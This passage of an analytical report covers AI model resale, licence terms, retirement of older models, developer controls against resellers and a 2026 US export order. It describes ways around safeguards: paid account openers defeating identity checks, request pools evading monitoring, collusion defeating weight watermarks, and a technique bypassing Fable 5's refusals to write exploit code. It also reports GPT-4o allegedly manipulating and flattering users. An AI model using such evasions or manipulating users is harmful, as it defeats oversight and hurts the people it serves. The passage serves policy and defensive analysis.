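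The dispute led Cursor to name Kimi K2.5 as the base model in its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), which also explains why the company chose it. Cursor promised to name the base model at launch next time. There was no public lawsuit or penalty. Moonshot got credit for its work only because an outsider found a name that Cursor had forgotten to hide. The model would have been harder to trace if Cursor had renamed it, since LLMmap often fails to identify the parent of an altered model.

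### Charging the companies that host Kimi K3

Moonshot AI wrote stricter licence terms for K3, which it released four months after the Cursor dispute. Larger companies that sell K3 as a service, letting customers send it their own requests or fine-tune it, must make a separate agreement before they use it commercially. This requirement does not cover apps that use K3 only within particular features, or services that only relay requests to a model hosted elsewhere. OpenRouter therefore does not need an agreement to relay requests, but the companies that host K3 for its customers may need one.

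The licence also exempts companies that use K3 only internally and those that get it through one of Moonshot's certified partners. A company in Cursor's position could avoid both the separate agreement and the display rule by using a certified host. Moonshot would then have to deal with a limited number of hosts, but not with most of their customers. Graham and Xu call the $20 million threshold "comically low" because nearly every cloud company that resells models exceeds it.

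The terms have had some commercial effect. In August, Reuters' *Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over K3 revenue sharing* cited people familiar with the talks, who said Moonshot wanted up to 30% of the three companies' revenue from K3. They said it had already signed similar agreements with some smaller cloud companies. Chinasoft International, a Chinese company, had publicly confirmed one such agreement. These deals suggest that companies with customers and reputations to protect take the licence seriously, even though nobody has tested in court whether Moonshot owns a copyright in the weights.

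Moonshot would still have to find out how much a host had sold. If a cloud company sold a trillion output tokens at $15 per million, it would take in $15 million, and a 30% share would be $4.5 million. If the company reported only 800 billion tokens, Moonshot would receive $3.6 million, $900,000 less than it was owed. Moonshot could not detect the underreporting from the weights, because the host runs its own copy. According to Reuters, auditing token use was one of the unresolved questions in the talks.

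K3's size makes this approach more practical. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, and analysts told Reuters that few customers would want to pay for the computers to run it themselves. Most will therefore use a hosting company that Moonshot can identify and negotiate with. Developers of models that run on a laptop lack this advantage because their users do not need a host.

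## What happens to older versions after a developer retires them?

Anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model can keep running it for as long as they like. When Runway took down its page for Stable Diffusion 1.5, users turned to other copies. The developer of a closed model can switch it off, but usually does so in one place at a time, so customers may still be able to buy access months after the developer removes the model from its own app.

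### Different closing dates for the same model

OpenAI's plan for GPT-5.5 is typical. Business Today's *OpenAI to retire GPT 5.5 from ChatGPT, Work and Codex* reported in September 2026 that subscribers would lose the model on 14 October in ChatGPT, ChatGPT Work and the coding tool Codex. Developers could still use it through the API. Codex accepts either a ChatGPT subscription or an API key, so two Codex users could have different models to choose from. *Новую GPT-5.5 уже отправляют на пенсию. Модель исчезнет из ChatGPT 14 октября* (Jin, 2026) adds that the change covered business and university plans.

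Both articles appeared before the change, so they document OpenAI's plan but not the removal. GPT-5.5 stayed available through the API and still had no shutdown date there on 1 December, according to TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026). A cybersecurity version, gpt-5.5-cyber-preview, will close on 1 February 2027. OpenAI advises users of this version to move to the most capable cyber model available to them, which will depend on which models OpenAI has approved them to use.

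A model can also remain in a developer's app after it leaves the API. OpenAI removed GPT-4.5 from the API in July 2025 but let paying ChatGPT users keep it until June 2026. Other companies' products can have their own retirement dates. *The Codex Model Sunset* (2026) reports that older coding models left Codex in April, GitHub's Copilot in June and OpenAI's API in July. Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud set their own schedules for Claude models, according to TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026).

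After OpenAI shuts down a model, API requests for it return an error. Google planned instead to redirect requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash to newer models from 1 December 2026, so customers' programs would keep working. Google announced this in advance, so it isn't fraud, but a researcher who missed the notice could attribute the new model's answers to the old one, as if a reseller had substituted it.

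OpenAI says developers may in some cases be able to keep using a model after its API shutdown by arranging dedicated capacity, meaning computers reserved for them. A large customer could therefore still have access to a model that everyone else has lost. Customers who fine-tuned a model on OpenAI's servers lose their version when OpenAI shuts down the base model.

### GPT-4o

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024 and has removed it from ChatGPT twice, first in August 2025, when it introduced GPT-5. Users objected so strongly that OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers within days. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced it would retire the model from ChatGPT on 13 February. The company said newer models offered the warmth and creative help that people had liked in GPT-4o, and that only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day.

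OpenAI said 0.1% of daily users used GPT-4o but didn't give the number of people. That share would be 100,000 people for every 100 million daily users. A petition argued that the figure understated demand because ChatGPT kept switching people to GPT-5 and free users could not choose GPT-4o. This is a reasonable objection to using 0.1% to measure how many people wanted the model, though it may still be a fair measure of how many used it.

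OpenAI closed the other routes to GPT-4o over the following 11 months:

| Route to GPT-4o | Closing date | Days after removal from ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 13 February 2026 | 0 |
| chatgpt-4o-latest, the API version that followed ChatGPT's | 17 February 2026 | 4 |
| Custom GPTs (chatbots that customers had configured) on business and university plans | 3 April 2026 | 49 |
| API version of May 2024 | 23 October 2026 | 252 |
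| API versions of August and November 2024 | 14 January 2027 (planned) | 335 |

The January date had not changed by early December, according to Digital Matters' *AI Model Deadlines, December 15 to January 22* (2026). OpenAI announced the date only three months ahead, although its policy is to give at least six months' notice for generally available models unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster shutdown. Its retirement list doesn't explain the shorter notice.

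OpenAI said in January that nothing was changing in the API, but it removed chatgpt-4o-latest from the API four days after removing GPT-4o from ChatGPT, on a date it had announced in November. The GPT-4o versions that stayed available longer dated from 2024, so people who had grown used to the 2025 ChatGPT version could use only older ones.

An outside company with an API key could still build a product on those versions. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) warned website owners that their plugins might run on the smaller GPT-4o mini, which closes on the same day. With OpenAI's permission, a chat service for GPT-4o's admirers could also have used the API. ITHome's *下架 8 个月，GPT-4o 的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026) reports that at least one admirer was still holding live video conversations with GPT-4o in October, but it doesn't name the service he used.

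After the API closes, a reseller that advertises GPT-4o must be getting it from a cloud platform that still hosts it or from a customer with dedicated capacity, or else be selling something else. Buyers will also find it harder to check which model they are getting, because Model Equality Testing will work only with official answers saved before the shutdown.

### Mythos Preview after the export order

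In June 2026, a week after Anthropic switched off Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in response to the US export order, some early testers could still use Mythos Preview, the older version from April, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026). Cisco and Dragos, an industrial cybersecurity company, confirmed that they still had access, while ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, had lost it.

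The order probably did not cover Mythos Preview, which left Anthropic free to decide who could keep it. Nationality is a less likely explanation for who kept access. Cisco and Dragos are American, but Anthropic had switched off the newer models for Americans too, and Cisco employs many foreign nationals. ENISA may have been using Mythos 5, or Anthropic may have cut off foreign organisations as a precaution.

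If this reading is right, the case shows a weakness of orders that name particular versions. The developer knows exactly which models to switch off, but the order does not cover other versions with similar abilities. In this case, the order left out a version that Anthropic had thought too dangerous for general release. A developer could also make a small change to a banned model and offer it under a new name until the government updated the order.

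Leaving out the preview was a serious gap if the government wanted to keep foreign nationals away from a model with Mythos's hacking abilities. The gap mattered less if the government was worried about the jailbreak of Fable 5, because the public had never had access to the preview. Leaving the preview on also let some of the approved organisations keep finding and repairing flaws.

### Are older versions more dangerous?

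An older model is usually less capable than its replacement, so it gives an attacker less help, but its refusals may be easier to bypass. OpenAI's own tests of forbidden cyber requests suggest that an attacker would get past GPT-5.6 Sol's refusals almost five times as often as GPT-6 Astra's. The comparison does not show which model would do more harm, because one successful request to Astra could help an attacker more than several to Sol.

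OpenAI plans to remove GPT-5.6 Sol from ChatGPT on 23 December 2026, but by 18 November it had not scheduled the model's removal from the API. TechRadar's *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* (2026) reports that one user who objected to the retirement called the model the only one usable for cybersecurity research. The user may have found it better at the work. But if stronger safeguards make newer models refuse too many legitimate requests, honest researchers could stay on an older version, along with people who want it for attacks.

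OpenAI's *Deprecations* defines "legacy" models as ones that no longer receive updates. Such a model keeps its known flaws, and people have more time to find and share ways around its refusals. The developer of a closed model can still protect it by improving the filters around it.

How users reach an older model also affects which safeguards they get. In 2025, OpenAI began moving ChatGPT conversations that showed signs of acute distress to models that handled them better, even if the user had chosen another model. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe this as part of ChatGPT, so a company that built its own companion app on GPT-4o might have had to provide similar protection itself. The risk was serious for GPT-4o because seven lawsuits filed in November 2025 alleged that the model manipulated users' emotions in long conversations. Retiring it from ChatGPT while leaving it in the API reduced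 the number of users but may have left some of the most attached ones with less protection.

A newer version can also be more dangerous than the one it replaces. In June 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its o4-mini model less than a week after releasing it, because automated monitoring had detected more answers that appeared to break its rules. Weeks earlier, it had reversed an update that made GPT-4o flatter users. In both cases OpenAI needed a working older version to go back to. If it had deleted each version as soon as the replacement arrived, it would have had to keep running the faulty model or withdraw it without a replacement.

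### Reasons to keep old versions

A business that has tested its product with one model cannot assume the next will behave the same way. OpenAI advises customers to send typical requests to both models and compare the answers, speed and cost before switching. At the prices TecAdmin lists, a company that sends GPT-5 mini 100 million input tokens a month and receives 20 million output tokens pays $65. The same usage would cost $200 with the recommended replacement, GPT-6.1 Terra. It would cost $20 with GPT-6 Luna, but the company would have to check that the smaller model was good enough.

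Researchers need old versions to repeat earlier experiments. If a study finds that a closed model gives dangerous medical advice and the developer then retires the model, nobody outside the company can check the result on the same model. Other researchers can still read the published answers, but they can't try different questions. Correct answers from a newer model wouldn't show whether the first study was right.

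Many of the people who objected to losing GPT-4o were attached to its manner. By October 2026, nearly 24,000 people had signed a petition to keep it, and in February more than 30 held a vigil outside OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters. ITHome also cites a study of almost 1,500 posts, which found that some of the people trying to save the model relied on it for work and others thought of it as a companion. These numbers show that the attachment is real, but they provide little evidence about whether continued access is good for the people who feel it.

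OpenAI's main argument against keeping every model available is the cost of computing power. In November it said it would generally retire models two generations behind the newest, to free computers for more capable ones. ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-5.6」終了予告にユーザー反発 「GPT-4o」に続き、旧モデルの存続求める声* reports that some GPT-5.6 users replied that they would accept usage limits or pay extra for an older model. A surcharge could cover the cost of the computers, but OpenAI would still have to maintain the model and its safeguards.

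### Preserving the weights without offering the model

A developer can stop serving a model and still keep its weights. In November 2025, Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every model it had publicly released for at least as long as the company exists. It acknowledged that retirement hurts users who value a particular model and limits research on older ones. Anthropic could therefore bring a model back, but the promise does not give anyone a right to use a retired model.

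Storing a retired model's weights costs far less than keeping servers ready to answer requests. The developer still has to protect the weights, since a thief could run a retired model as easily as a current one, but an archive can stay offline, which makes it harder to steal from than a working service. The developer could also let outside researchers experiment with the model on its own computers without giving them the weights.

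In July 2026, a coalition of GPT-4o's supporters, led by an Austrian digital rights group, called on OpenAI to publish the weights of the March 2025 version under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, or at least to promise not to delete them. OpenAI had not responded by October, according to ITHome. The coalition pointed out that OpenAI's safety report of August 2024 had rated GPT-4o a low risk for cyberattacks, biological threats and autonomous action. But the same report rated the model's persuasive abilities a medium risk, and was published seven months before the version the coalition wants. Publishing the weights would let researchers and admirers keep the model permanently, but OpenAI could not withdraw it if the lawsuits or later research revealed a serious danger.

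## How can developers detect resale and act against it?

A developer can quickly close a reseller's account, but must first identify it. Anthropic works hardest to keep out users in China, so its controls are the best documented. Customers encounter some of these controls at sign-up and others only after months of use.

### Location and payment

A new Claude customer must appear to be in a country where Anthropic sells. Qian reports that customers also need a phone number, a payment card from outside China and a matching billing address. These checks stop people in China who sign up with their own details, but do little against transfer stations, which have servers in supported countries and buy phone numbers and cards from suppliers.

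According to Il Sole 24 Ore, Anthropic has started checking users' time zones, connection methods and network settings for inconsistencies. A computer set to Shanghai time that connects from Los Angeles would stand out, but its owner might be an engineer on a business trip. Singapore and China keep the same time, so comparing clock times would not expose a user in China who connects through Singapore.

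Blocking suspicious internet addresses can also shut out innocent people. The Hacker News reported Okta's warning that people who run networks of bots can send their traffic through home connections with no history of abuse. A developer that blocks such an address may lock out the household that pays for the connection.

### Identity checks

In April 2026 Anthropic began asking some users to prove who they are. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says users may be asked when they try to use certain functions, or during a routine check. They must show a physical passport, driving licence or national identity card to a camera, and may also have to take a live selfie. Anthropic rejects photocopies, digital IDs and temporary paper documents. Gadget Review's *Claude Users Could Be Forced to Verify With Government ID* reports that the policy covers the consumer plans. ID Tech's *Anthropic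 Adds ID Verification for Claude Capabilities via Persona* notes that Anthropic has not said what share of users it will check.

A successful check is good evidence that someone with a valid document and a matching face was present, but not of who will use the account the next day. Anthropic also checks only some users. Qian wrote in her acknowledgements that she could still use Claude from mainland China, through a connection in Singapore, without triggering a check.

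Resellers have responded by paying people to open accounts. For *The Indonesians Paid $1 to Open Claude Accounts for Chinese Strangers*, the journalist Francis Cheng interviewed a 24-year-old Indonesian woman who earned 16,000 rupiah, about $1, for opening a Claude account and buying a subscription with a card the brokers supplied. A university student recruited about 20 others and kept a little over $1 of the roughly $3 paid for each completed job. Some devices required a face check, and the job ended if it failed. Neither woman knew who would use the accounts.

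On 8 November an Indonesian publication counted 28 online offers from 16 sellers to help with Claude's identity checks. Prices started at 65 yuan, or about $9. One seller warned that Anthropic might close the account straight after the check and offered no refund.

At that price, identity checks would hurt some resellers much more than others. A reseller who shares a $200 subscription among customers already pays about 1,400 yuan, so a 65-yuan check adds less than 5%. But a merchant who registers accounts to collect Anthropic's $5 credit can sell each credit for only about 5 yuan. Even if a check cost only $3 (about 20 yuan), which is what the student's brokers paid per job, it would wipe out the profit. Checking every new API account could therefore probably end this credit farming.

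The checks reduce honest users' privacy. The verification company Persona collects and holds images of their documents and faces. Anthropic says that it can view these images when necessary, for example to review an appeal, but does not copy them or use them to train its models. Gadget Review reports that Persona also collects measurements of facial geometry, which count as biometric data. Users cannot change their faces if this data is stolen, as they could change a password. ID Tech reports that the US Government Accountability Office has warned about the concentration of identity data in such companies.

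The Indonesian recruits take a different risk, because an investigation of misuse could lead first to the person who opened the account. This trade existed before it supplied Claude accounts. One broker told Cheng that most of the people who verify Claude accounts for him used to verify accounts at cryptocurrency exchanges. Cheng writes that the 30,000 rupiah offered for such a check in 2024 was about 98% below what a buyer in Beijing paid for someone's documents in 2019. The comparison shows how little the person who takes the risk earns, but it doesn't show how far the market price fell, because it sets a worker's pay against a customer's price.

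### Who owns the customer?

A business customer can operate in one country but be controlled from another. In September 2025, Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) extended its ban to organisations controlled through ownership from regions where it does not sell, wherever they operate. The ban covers any company more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in such a region. Anthropic argued that Chinese law can compel these companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and that they could use Claude for military purposes or distillation.

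Indirect ownership can be hard to judge from percentages alone. Suppose a Chinese company owns 60% of a Singapore holding company, which owns 60% of a German software firm. The Chinese company has only a 36% economic share of the German firm, but it can outvote the other owners at both levels. That control would probably bring the German firm under the ban.

The rule excludes companies because of what their owners might do, whether or not the companies themselves have misused anything. Volvo Cars, for example, seems to fall under it because the Chinese company Geely owns most of its shares. Anthropic also gives up sales, and an executive put the effect on revenue in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars", according to CNA's *AI giant Anthropic expands restrictions on Chinese entities*, an AFP report. A lawyer quoted in the report called the rule the first formal public ban of its kind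 by a major American AI company, but expected a modest commercial effect.

Ten months later, the Financial Times reported that large Chinese companies were still using Claude. According to OODA Loop's *Anthropic moves to close loopholes that allow Chinese access to Claude*, the payments company Ant had given employees corporate accounts through an internal network connected to its Singapore business. Ant's link to that business was publicly known, so this was the kind of arrangement Anthropic had written the rule to prevent, and if the report is right, Anthropic failed to enforce it.

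Resellers reportedly also sign enterprise contracts through shell companies, some of them in the Middle East, according to DT Next. These are a harder problem because the registered owner may be a local person with no apparent connection to China who is acting for someone else. Anthropic could ask who finances the company and what it sells, but a real startup may also have few employees, no customers and heavy token use.

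Cloud platforms complicate all these checks. A customer who uses Claude through Amazon or Microsoft usually has an account with the cloud company, which takes the payment and knows most about the buyer. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban* lists Microsoft's Azure among the routes that Chinese companies allegedly used. If Anthropic closes a reseller's direct account without telling its cloud partners, the reseller may be able to keep using Claude through one of them. The partners can help by sharing what they know about buyers, though they also earn money from the traffic.

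### OpenAI's rules for restricted cyber access

OpenAI's terms for its Daybreak programme focus on what approved customers do with their access. They ban customers from sharing it with outsiders, whether those outsiders are in the United States or China. Anthropic's ownership rule would not by itself exclude an American-owned reseller, and its identity checks confirm who a person is but not whom they work for.

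OpenAI also approves each organisation before reducing safeguards for it, so it has fewer customers to watch and knows roughly what each should be doing. If a firm with ten analysts started sending requests at all hours, OpenAI could ask it to explain. Strict vetting is easier to justify here because it affects only organisations that apply for reduced safeguards. Vetting ordinary subscribers as strictly would burden millions of people who only want help with an email or a spreadsheet.

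Neither approach would easily catch an approved firm that quietly runs a few requests for someone else, because those requests would look to OpenAI like the firm's own work.

### Monitoring a pool of accounts

After a customer opens an account, the developer can watch for signs that other people are using it. But 30 people sharing one account through a transfer station may look like one busy programmer with unusually varied projects. If the station instead spreads one person's requests over 30 accounts, each account may look almost idle.

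Anthropic's accusations of September 2026 include examples of both light and heavy use per account. It said that Moonshot had sent some of its own customers' requests to Claude and passed off the answers as its Kimi model's. Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts over ten days, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*. That is an average of fewer than six requests per account per day. ThePrint reported that Anthropic also attributed to Alibaba a peak of nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. If all those accounts were active that day, they averaged at most about 860 exchanges each.

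A limit of 500 requests per account per day would have flagged many of the accounts attributed to Alibaba, but it would probably have missed nearly all of those attributed to Moonshot. It might also have flagged honest programmers whose coding agents send hundreds of requests a day.

The developer therefore has to compare accounts. In the distillation cases it announced in February, Anthropic relied on matching internet addresses, request metadata and signs of shared infrastructure, according to Particle.news' *Anthropic Alleges DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax Ran 24,000 Fake Accounts*. Qian describes Clio, an Anthropic system that looks for patterns across many conversations. It found a network of automated accounts that used similarly structured prompts to write spam for search engines, and Anthropic banned them. Spam is easy to recognise because it is repetitive. Requests from hundreds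 of unrelated programmers have much less in common, as do the steps of a harmful project deliberately divided among accounts.

None of these signs is conclusive. Students at one university, for example, may share an internet address and send similar questions before an exam. Outsiders also have to take Anthropic's attributions largely on trust, because the company holds the records, and it is also the injured party. The Chinese government has rejected similar claims by US intelligence agencies.

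Monitoring can also expose people who never chose to deal with the developer. Kimi's users did not know that some of their requests went to Anthropic, according to Inc. Russia. One of them, an engineer, accidentally revealed internal code and working credentials from several large Chinese technology companies. Anthropic's own customers may object to monitoring too. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger thezvi, lists problems with data retention for Fable among the reasons for Anthropic's weaker third quarter, and notes that the company discusses them in its October 2026 share-offering filing. Anthropic also presents trusted access programmes in the filing as a protection against misuse, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*.

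Anthropic can make resale less rewarding even when it cannot identify the reseller. Inc. Russia reports that Claude now shows only a summary of its reasoning by default, which makes recorded conversations less useful for training another model. Honest developers also lose detail that might help them find out why the model made a mistake.

### What does closing an account achieve?

Xiaopai Liu, who runs a Chinese AI image service, told Cheng that he had lost nearly 20 Claude accounts to bans. He usually needs six or seven at once, and for a while he replaced each one he lost. But by late November he had added three Gemini accounts, after one of Google's models solved a problem that Claude could not. He said that if he lost another Claude account, he might spend the money on Gemini instead. Repeated bans seem to have mattered more once he had a good alternative.

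Bans also leave buyers dependent on sellers who may not deliver. Macheng Shen, an independent AI researcher, lost two accounts and then paid a reseller about $190 for a third, which he could never open. The reseller offered a refund only after Shen complained publicly.

Suspending an account can disrupt an innocent customer's work. In its September report, Anthropic describes extortionists who stole a company's API key and used it for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations. Anthropic could stop them by cancelling the key, but the customer's own software would also stop working until someone installed a new key. Customers who think Anthropic has suspended them by mistake can log in and appeal, but a programmer who depends on Claude may lose work while waiting for an answer.

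### Microsoft's case against Storm-2139

In December 2024, Microsoft sued a group of ten unidentified resellers in a federal court in Virginia under laws on computer intrusion, copyright and racketeering. In *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), Microsoft calls the group Storm-2139 and alleges that its members collected customers' credentials exposed online and used them to get into AI services. The members then allegedly altered what the services could do and resold access, with instructions for making harmful images, including sexual depictions of celebrities. The services included Azure OpenAI, through which Microsoft hosts OpenAI's models, according to Akin's *Microsoft Files Amended Complaint in Case Against Malicious Use*.

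Microsoft filed the complaint under seal, so the group had no public warning. The court issued a temporary restraining order and a preliminary injunction, which allowed Microsoft to seize a website the group relied on. After the court unsealed the case in January 2025, members began blaming one another, some apparently in messages to Microsoft's lawyers. Others published the lawyers' personal details.

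On 27 February Microsoft named four defendants, whom it described as being at the centre of the network:

| Name | Alias | Location |
|---|---|---|
| Arian Yadegarnia | Fiz | Iran |
| Alan Krysiak | Drago | United Kingdom |
| Ricky Yuen | cg-dot | Hong Kong |
| Phát Phùng Tấn | Asakuri | Vietnam |

Microsoft had also identified two people in Illinois and Florida but withheld their names to protect possible criminal investigations. It said it was preparing to refer members of the group to law enforcement in the United States and elsewhere. It is unclear whether prosecutors charged anyone or whether Microsoft recovered any money.

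Because of the lawsuit, the group lost its website and some of its members lost their anonymity. Microsoft called the lawsuit a powerful deterrent. The arguments among members show that they were alarmed, but not that fewer people now sell stolen access.

A developer would have a harder case against a transfer station that pays for its accounts. Storm-2139 allegedly used other people's credentials, while a transfer station may have opened its accounts itself and then broken the terms of service. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people do not break the main American computer-crime law merely by misusing information they are entitled to obtain. The developer could still sue for breach of contract, or for fraud if the reseller lied when it signed up, but it would have to find the operator and persuade a court in the operator's country to enforce the judgment.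 There is no well-documented lawsuit of this kind against a Chinese transfer station.

### Tracing leaked weights

A developer that gives model weights to several partners can first mark each partner's copy differently to help identify the source of a leak, since account records do not help with this.

One way to trace a leaked copy is to choose 1,000 weights and raise or lower each by a tiny amount, using a different secret pattern for each partner. If a copy leaks, the developer compares its changes with every partner's pattern. An unmodified copy matches its recipient's pattern at all 1,000 positions and anyone else's at about 500, by chance. If fine-tuning has disturbed the marks and the best match is only 600 positions, the probability that any unrelated pattern among 50 partners would match that well by chance is still less than one in 20 million.

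This calculation assumes that other changes to the weights are unrelated to the patterns. Someone who stores the weights with fewer bits may round the small changes away. Two partners can also compare their copies to find where the patterns differ. If they pick one version at random at each of those roughly 500 positions, each partner's pattern would still match the result at about 750 positions, so the developer could identify both. The evidence gets weaker as more partners cooperate.

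A second kind of mark is a secret question to which one partner's copy gives an unusual answer. The developer can test a suspicious online service by asking it the question, without needing its weights. Further training may remove the answer, and an operator who knows the question can block it.

A mark identifies which copy leaked, but not who leaked it. A hacker may have stolen it from the partner, or an employee may have taken it without the partner's knowledge. Mistral's chief executive blamed a customer's employee for leaking a watermarked model, but the watermark alone could not show that an employee was responsible. Marks also don't help if a thief takes an unmarked copy from the developer.

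If a suspected copy has no mark, the developer can test whether it shares an ancestor with the original. Training normally starts from random weights, so there is no reason to expect two separately trained models to have their neurons, the small units within each layer, in the same order. A fine-tuned copy usually keeps the original order. The developer measures how similar the neurons at corresponding positions are, then shuffles one model's neurons 999 times, measuring again each time. If the unshuffled models are more similar than all 999 shuffled versions, the probability of getting that result from unrelated models is one in 1,000.

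A thief can defeat this simple version by rearranging the neurons and their connections without changing the model's answers. The tester then has to pair up the neurons another way, for example by comparing how they respond to the same text. Even a strong match does not show which model came first, or that anyone stole anything. Mistral built its leaked model on Llama 2, so the leaked model would also appear related to thousands of others legitimately built from Llama 2. A distilled model would usually appear unrelated, because its developer can start from new random weights and copy only the answers.

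The tester also needs both sets of weights. If the thief offers the model only through an API, the developer has to rely on the model's answers, and LLMmap identified the parents of altered models in only a minority of cases. If the thief uses the model privately, the developer may have nothing to test.

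## What can governments restrict after a model is released?

A developer can close a reseller's accounts one by one, but a government can force the developer to withdraw a model from everyone. The US government did this to Anthropic in June 2026, and Anthropic complied within hours. Governments have much less power over resellers, who can reopen under another name, and over people who have already downloaded a model's weights.

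### The June 2026 export order

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Three days later, it received a letter from the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. He told the company to get a licence before giving any "foreign person" anywhere in the world access to either model, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report. The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees.

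US export rules define a foreign person as anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident, or any organisation incorporated abroad. Anthropic had no reliable way to check in real time whether a user was a foreign person, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its identity checks would not have been enough, because they covered only some users and accepted driving licences, which usually don't show nationality. Even a passport could mislead, because a French citizen with US permanent residence is not a foreign person.

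Two weeks later, on 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations. The list had more than 100 American companies and federal agencies on it, Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* quotes Lutnick's second letter, which also covered those organisations' foreign employees and Anthropic's own. The Commerce Department had considered "diversion risks", the chance that the model would end up with someone else, and Lutnick found the safeguards appropriate, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

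The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company was still coordinating with the government over Mythos access for its other partners, including foreign ones. So for a time officials decided who could use Mythos 5, which Anthropic had previously decided itself. On 26 June OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request.

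### Why did the government act?

Lutnick gave no reason in his letter, though some of the rules he cited concern technology that foreign military-intelligence agencies could use. David Sacks, who gave the fullest public explanation, said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government, reportedly Amazon, had found a way around Fable's safeguards, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein reported in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that Sacks described the result as making a "cyber weapon" usable.

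Anthropic replied on the day of the order that the technique was narrow and amounted to asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws. It had seen Fable find only a few minor, already known vulnerabilities this way. On 30 June, the company added that Amazon's researchers had also got Fable to write code showing how to exploit one of the flaws. This may be what Sacks had in mind. But Anthropic tested eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, and found that all of them could write the same demonstration.

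If these tests are right, the order could not have kept this particular ability from foreigners, because they could get it from a Chinese model. But Anthropic ran the tests itself and had billions of dollars at stake. The government may also have worried more about what else the technique might unlock than about the one demonstration. Anthropic trained a new filter that it said blocked the technique more than 99% of the time, though the filter also blocked harmless programming requests more often.

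In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told a House committee that the decision was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. He would not confirm or deny a report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House beforehand. According to S&P Global (2026), Kessler also said that other departments had not reviewed the order, because the law did not require it. The State, Defense and Energy departments normally review applications for export licences.

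Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted Congress to set a fair and transparent procedure for doing so. It also proposed a common scale for judging ways around a model's safeguards. The scale would consider how much ability a technique adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on added ability because weaker models could do the same work. A shared scale would make such disputes easier to settle, but the companies drafting it also make the products the government might restrict.

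### Does using a model count as an export?

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can send a company a private "is informed" letter that immediately imposes a licence requirement on particular exports, without public consultation. It has used such letters fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls” Directive* (2026) calls the breadth of the Anthropic order unprecedented because it covered every foreign national in the world.

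Lutnick cited two legal powers. The Commerce Department can place interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security, and BIS can require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence agencies in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that these agencies might want models with strong hacking abilities, but that does not explain why a Canadian business such as a bakery should need a licence to use Fable.

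Both powers also apply only if the model counts as something export law controls and a foreigner's use of it counts as an export. The regulations define technology as information required to develop, produce or use some other item. Rozenshtein argues that a model's weights fit export law best, but API customers never receive them. A control on the weights alone would mainly have affected Anthropic's foreign employees, including researchers who might have helped fix the problem.

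Some of the model's answers might also count as technology. For example, if Mythos explained how to operate export-controlled hacking software, the explanation could be information required to use a controlled item. But Lutnick restricted the models as a whole and did not say which controlled items they helped people develop or use. Most of Fable's answers, such as emails and ordinary code, would be unrelated to such items.

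It is even less clear that answering a foreigner's question exports the model. Releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. But BIS said in 2016 that merely potential access to technology is not a release, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out. A Fable customer sees the model's answer but not its weights, source code or design.

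In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had also told companies that using cloud software remotely is not an export if the provider does not transfer the technology or source code. Those opinions were still on its website when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic. Cloud companies had relied on them for years to serve foreign customers without licences.

The government's best argument may be that customers could use distillation to copy some of the model's abilities. Harvard Law Review compares this with object code, the version of a program that a computer runs. Giving object code to a foreigner in the United States is not a deemed export, even though a skilled programmer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. Distillation seems even less like a release, because it produces a different model and does not reveal the original weights. But the object-code exemption does not apply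 to customers abroad, so for them the government has to overcome the advisory opinions instead.

Even if the government is right about the law, restricting foreigners inside the country can hurt American businesses. In ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod*, the former White House official Chris McGuire said that the Biden administration had generally exempted emerging technologies from the deemed-export rules because it worried about this effect. AI companies employ many foreign researchers, so the rules would affect them more than most companies.

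### Legion LegalTech v. United States

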